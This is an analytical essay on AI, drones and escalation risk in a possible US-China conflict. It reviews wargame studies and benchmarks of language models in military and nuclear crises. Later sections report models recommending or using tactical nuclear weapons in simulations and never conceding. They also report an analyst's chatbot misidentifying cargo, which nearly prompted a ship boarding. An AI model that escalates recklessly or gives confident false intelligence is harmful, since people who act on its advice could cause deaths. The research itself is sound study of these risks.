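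The word "also" in Wasser's post shows that she was asking for cheap systems alongside expensive ones. She specified reusable drones, although the new drone was best known for one-way attacks. She doesn't mention autonomy in the post, and her argument doesn't depend on it, since a cheap drone can have a pilot or fly to coordinates entered before launch.

On 18 September 2025, Wasser commented on Taiwan's plans to develop or buy weapons from six American and Canadian companies. The deals included an autonomous underwater drone made by the American company Anduril. Wasser wrote that Taiwan was acquiring what it needed for "a credible defense", and that this was how to create a "hellscape" if that was the aim. Her comment supports buying autonomous systems but does not address how far they should choose their own targets.

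The Pentagon soon moved in the direction that Wasser had urged. US forces used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that by mid-March the Pentagon planned to mass-produce the drone, called LUCAS. Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran* describes such drones as slow, loud and lightly armed, with navigation that an enemy can jam, though engineers can upgrade LUCAS's software as AI improves. LUCAS's use against Iran shows that the United States has adopted cheap drones, but it's weak evidence of how they would fare against China's defenses.

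In November 2026, CNAS listed under Wasser's name a video roundtable, hosted by the trade publication Breaking Defense, on missile defense lessons from Ukraine and Iran and their relevance to China. According to *Missile Defense Lessons From Ukraine and Iran Face a Pacific Test* (Reyes, 2026), the outlet's main caution was that the systems that work in Ukraine may not be the ones a Pacific war requires. This is the outlet's summary of a group discussion, not a statement by Wasser, and it concerns which defenses would transfer to the Pacific rather than how much autonomy they should have. It fits CNAS's finding about geography.

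### When no one is aboard

Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell write in a footnote that, because no crew is at risk, drones make war more tempting but also reduce the risk of escalation. They cite, among other work, experimental wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which players retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

A real case supports the same conclusion. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone (Foreign Policy Research Institute [FPRI], 2025). President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes beforehand because the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a crew seems to have mattered, though the United States still came within minutes of a deadly strike. This kind of restraint matters most before a war, because once thousands of people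 have died, the loss of one more drone is unlikely to change much.

The temptation to take risks is harder to measure. China already sends drones on frequent patrols over the East and South China Seas and, increasingly, near Taiwan, and CNAS describes some of China's drone use as harassment and intimidation. The other side may also be more willing to shoot at an uncrewed aircraft. Both effects would produce more incidents, which could outweigh the restraint that follows each one. In a hypothetical case, the chance that at least one incident escalates is 18 percent with ten incidents at 2 percent risk each, but 26 percent with thirty incidents at 1 percent each.

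Losing a drone is also very different from being hit by one. An Iranian drone killed six American service members at an operations center in Kuwait in the opening days of the 2026 war, Michigan Public reported. That November, after Iranian drones targeted an American radar site in Bahrain, US forces struck missile launch sites on Iran's Qeshm Island. Kuwait then said it had repelled an Iranian attack, its first in two months, and Bahrain said it had been hit too, according to Reyes. The United States and Iran were already fighting, so the drones didn't start the conflict, but their lack of crews did not prevent retaliation.

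When a weapon is autonomous, the other side may also not know whether anyone ordered a particular attack. The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy, and judges that the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against one. Beijing would rely on its coast guard, maritime militia and maritime safety agency to pressure Taiwan without starting a shooting war. Senior American policymakers would probably limit autonomous systems to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying "smart" mines, because of the risk of escalation and because it is hard to see how advanced AI models reach their decisions.

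This is a forecast about policymakers rather than a result from an exercise, but the reasoning is sound. In a blockade, each side has good reason to let the other fire first, and a weapon that might fire without human approval could lose that advantage. The exception for smart mines is odd, since a mine can also sink a ship without that approval. Perhaps policymakers would accept mines more readily because they stay in a known area instead of searching for targets.

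Despite this caution, the Belfer Center considers fully autonomous weapons necessary for Taiwan's defense where jamming makes communication impossible. It also warns that if the United States builds them, it could prompt China to build more of its own, and that the resulting arms race might favor China's larger and cheaper drone industry and could inadvertently cause the war Washington wants to prevent.

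## AI, faster decisions and human judgment

In October 2024, Wasser told The Wall Street Journal that digital wargaming "takes some of the human decision-making element away". She was talking about wargames, not about AI commanding real forces. Michaels and Gómez (2024), in *A Million People Play This Video Wargame. So Does the Pentagon*, describe how digital games, with help from AI, let militaries practice more cheaply and safely than in the field. They quote Wasser just after skeptics' complaint that players may understand a scenario less well because they can't inspect the software's algorithms.

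Players in the Gaming Lab's own games could challenge the staff's rules. In a computer game, a player sees that a ship sank but may not know whether the cause was a bad decision or a programmer's guess about radar. Software can also take over choices that players would otherwise make, such as which missile to fire at which target. Wasser's remark could refer to either problem.

She appears to have said very little else about AI in public. Her 2023 description of wargaming as "human-centric" is consistent with those remarks, but her 2025 posts about drones are about cost. Since joining Bloomberg, she doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Her view of AI in real military command is therefore unknown.

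Wargamers have since given AI larger roles. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, describes how the college uses language models (AI systems trained to produce text) to write detailed scenarios. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) tested a model as the opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. It put realistic pressure on the human players through economic coercion and deniable attacks. But Wolfe found it weak at representing leaders' psychology, friction between institutions and the volatile, personal decision-making she associates with Russia. These human factors are close to what Wasser worried about losing, though in Wolfe's test they concern the Red side, which plays the adversary.

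### From detection to approval

A decision cycle runs from noticing an event to acting on it. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher. An analyst spots the launcher, compares the image with other intelligence and works out what the launcher is doing. Planners decide whether it is worth attacking, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Then a commander approves or rejects the strike.

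AI can speed up every step before the final decision. Amir Husain, who co-wrote a book on AI and war, told Fortune (2026) that AI already helps the US military interpret satellite and electronic data and make tactical decisions. Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, writes in Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran and used AI to help set priorities and build strike packages. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said such tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He added, according to Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), that a human always makes the final decision.

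Whether that decision is meaningful depends partly on staffing. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* cites a figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If one officer spent half an hour on each target, the review would take 500 hours, which 21 officers working around the clock could finish in a day. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war. But if software proposed ten times as many targets, the same number of officers could spend only three minutes on each.

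More time would not help a reviewer who lacks independent information. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to GZERO Media, investigators found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. The Arms Control Association says it is unclear whether AI played any part. Whether or not it did, an officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated intelligence behind it will probably approve it. GZERO Media also describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a fast, confident system over a slower, more skeptical person.

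Scharre had argued more broadly a month earlier, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), that when one side uses autonomous swarms too fast for people to respond to, the other side also hands more tasks to machines. As those tasks expand to analyzing intelligence and choosing targets, people can no longer supervise everything and have to trust the system. His best example is from 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were "in the loop" both times, but automation had helped keep them from understanding what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

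Scharre and Wasser both worry about people who use a system without understanding it. In Wasser's case, the likely harm is a false lesson from a game, while Scharre is concerned with deaths and with a military that stops trusting a weapon it needs. He wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, with better testing, and blames the delays on bureaucracy and military culture rather than ethical rules. Nothing in Wasser's brief comment suggests she would disagree.

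The gains in speed are also uneven. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* that some of the US military services' early results had fallen short of the hype.

### Guam with minutes to decide

CNAS did not test how AI would have affected the exercise in which Red fired a nuclear weapon at Guam, and Wasser has not discussed that question. An example with invented numbers shows why time could matter.

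Suppose Red has software that estimates where incoming missiles are going. It raises an alarm for 95 percent of the salvos aimed at China's nuclear forces and a false alarm for 5 percent of the others. Over a long war, Blue fires 1,000 salvos, 20 of them at nuclear forces. The software flags 19 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28 percent, are correct, so calling the software "95 percent accurate" would be falsely reassuring.

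If Red has hours, it can wait for damage reports, see whether Blue has hit other nuclear sites and ask Washington what it intended. If it has minutes, it may have only the alarm and a list of recommended responses, including a strike on Guam. Blue then has the same problem when it sees a missile heading for Guam and can't tell what kind of warhead it carries. If the warhead is nuclear, Blue must judge whether it is a single shot or the first of many. An hour without a second detonation would help it judge, but it has to decide sooner. In this example, humans still control the decisions to use nuclear weapons, as both governments have promised.

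Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and staff need 15 to work out its target, leaders have five minutes to decide. Software that does the analysis in one minute would give them 19. They lose this benefit if they use the time saved to fire sooner, or if they fear that the other side will. AI therefore shortens deliberation most where crisis stability is already low.

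Better analysis could also prevent some mistakes. In the CSIS and MIT games, the Blue team that struck first did so because it wrongly thought it was losing. A program that compared actual losses with expected ones might have corrected that belief. In October 2025, a Hoover Institution panel moderated by Schneider discussed how AI might stabilize or escalate a crisis between the United States and China.

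Misread intentions are harder to correct with data. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Sharper images of the ships would not have shown the Chinese team why the Americans moved them.

AI can also introduce a misreading. Earlier in 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays CNN's account, which relied on four anonymous sources. One of them said the intelligence report "almost started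 a war." Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the tech world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. People put the chatbot's error into an intelligence report and prepared to act on it. Others had time to catch the mistake, but they might not have had time if a missile had been in flight.

### People and models in the same crisis

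The best direct comparison of people and language models comes from a game developed with Schneider's program at Hoover. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait.

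In the first of two moves, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told them, at random, that its accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then responded to a China that either sought to escalate or wanted to keep the status quo.

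Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of six players, with 80 games for each setup. They compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less by this measure. But the measure treats every action as equally important, and GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

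All three models chose more often than the human experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Asking for more disagreement did not help. The players' choice of actions also did not change significantly when the researchers described them all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths, though human teams of either kind would presumably behave differently.

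The human teams' choices changed with China's behavior, but not measurably with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. Each of the four groups had about 12 teams, so the study could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds up, experts set rules for an AI weapon without giving much weight to how well it worked, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human judgment as the safeguard.

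In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University adapted a Hoover scenario for a smaller exercise. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two versions of a committee of senior US officials, one played by people and the other simulated by GPT-4. In the scenario, Chinese vessels surround an American destroyer that has broken down near Taiwan. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns.

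The human players were bolder than GPT-4, which preferred diplomacy, defensive measures and limited sanctions. They authorized lethal force if necessary to reach the ship, ordered a cyberattack on Chinese jamming, and decided to escort merchant ships through the strait. China backed down when it faced the human players, but when it faced GPT-4 it seized Kinmen and Matsu, two small Taiwanese island groups near the mainland, and prepared to invade Taiwan itself.

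The exercise is better evidence that a cautious adviser can be dangerous in principle than that GPT-4's caution was dangerous. At face value, the model's restraint invited an attack, but there was only one game, and the Americans playing China had heard some of the human committee's discussions. The human committee had also decided not to defend Kinmen and Matsu by force, so its success depended on how China judged its general resolve.

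GPT-4 also ignored some questions, but it proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the people had not considered. In the debriefing, they said that if an assistant had suggested these ideas, they would probably have considered them and often adopted them.

### Experiments with newer models

The models in those two studies are several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew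 that this was an accident.

Every game included nuclear threats or posturing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Two of the games with deadlines ended in all-out nuclear war, though both times an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

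Payne's deadlines set the turn on which a game would end, often with a clear loser. They did not give a model less time to think on each turn, so the result should not be read as evidence about fast decisions. It more closely resembles the gamble by Red teams facing defeat in the CSIS and MIT games than a decision by a commander with three minutes to check a target.

Other games have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players representing two nuclear-armed states got through several turns of a border crisis without going to war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected more escalation, so they raised the stakes and gave one side tactical nuclear weapons. In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), Schneider discusses why models tend to escalate when the stakes become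 open-ended. How much they escalate evidently depends on the model and the scenario.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put different real countries in the same situations. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

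In the escalation scenarios, two Chinese models had the lowest and highest shares of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, ERNIE with 8 percent and GLM with 23 percent. Most of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect bias or a reasonable view of North Korea's position. The benchmark can't distinguish between the two because it has no correct answers.

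All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A commander who asks once has no way to know that asking again might produce a different recommendation. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but it would take longer, and speed was what made the model attractive.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both Payne's games and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, but the two sets of rates are not comparable. In Payne's games, a model had many turns to cross the nuclear threshold and faced an opponent that was also escalating. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice from a fixed list.

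### Simulated players and real commanders

These experiments can show a military choosing an AI adviser whether a model's advice is consistent, whether small changes in wording affect it, and which options the model tends to favor. They can't show how often a commander would follow the advice, because the models took the place of the decision-makers. War on the Rocks (2026) published a similar critique of studies like Payne's, arguing that they reveal little about nuclear conflicts that humans control.

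A person could make a model's advice safer or more dangerous. An experienced officer might dismiss a reckless recommendation, or might accept a moderate one that rests on a false report. The George Mason players' comments come closest to evidence on this, but the players were guessing afterwards about advice they had not received. The Chinese ship is one real case, but the press learned of it after officials had caught the error, and mistakes that nobody catches are much less likely to be reported as AI mistakes.

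Researchers could test the question more directly. The Hoover Institution provides materials for others to run its International Crisis War Game, which Schneider's team designed to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability. Researchers could give some human teams an AI adviser and others a human staff, vary the time they have to decide from minutes to hours, and have both kinds of adviser pass on the same false report. They could compare how often each kind of team noticed that the report was false.
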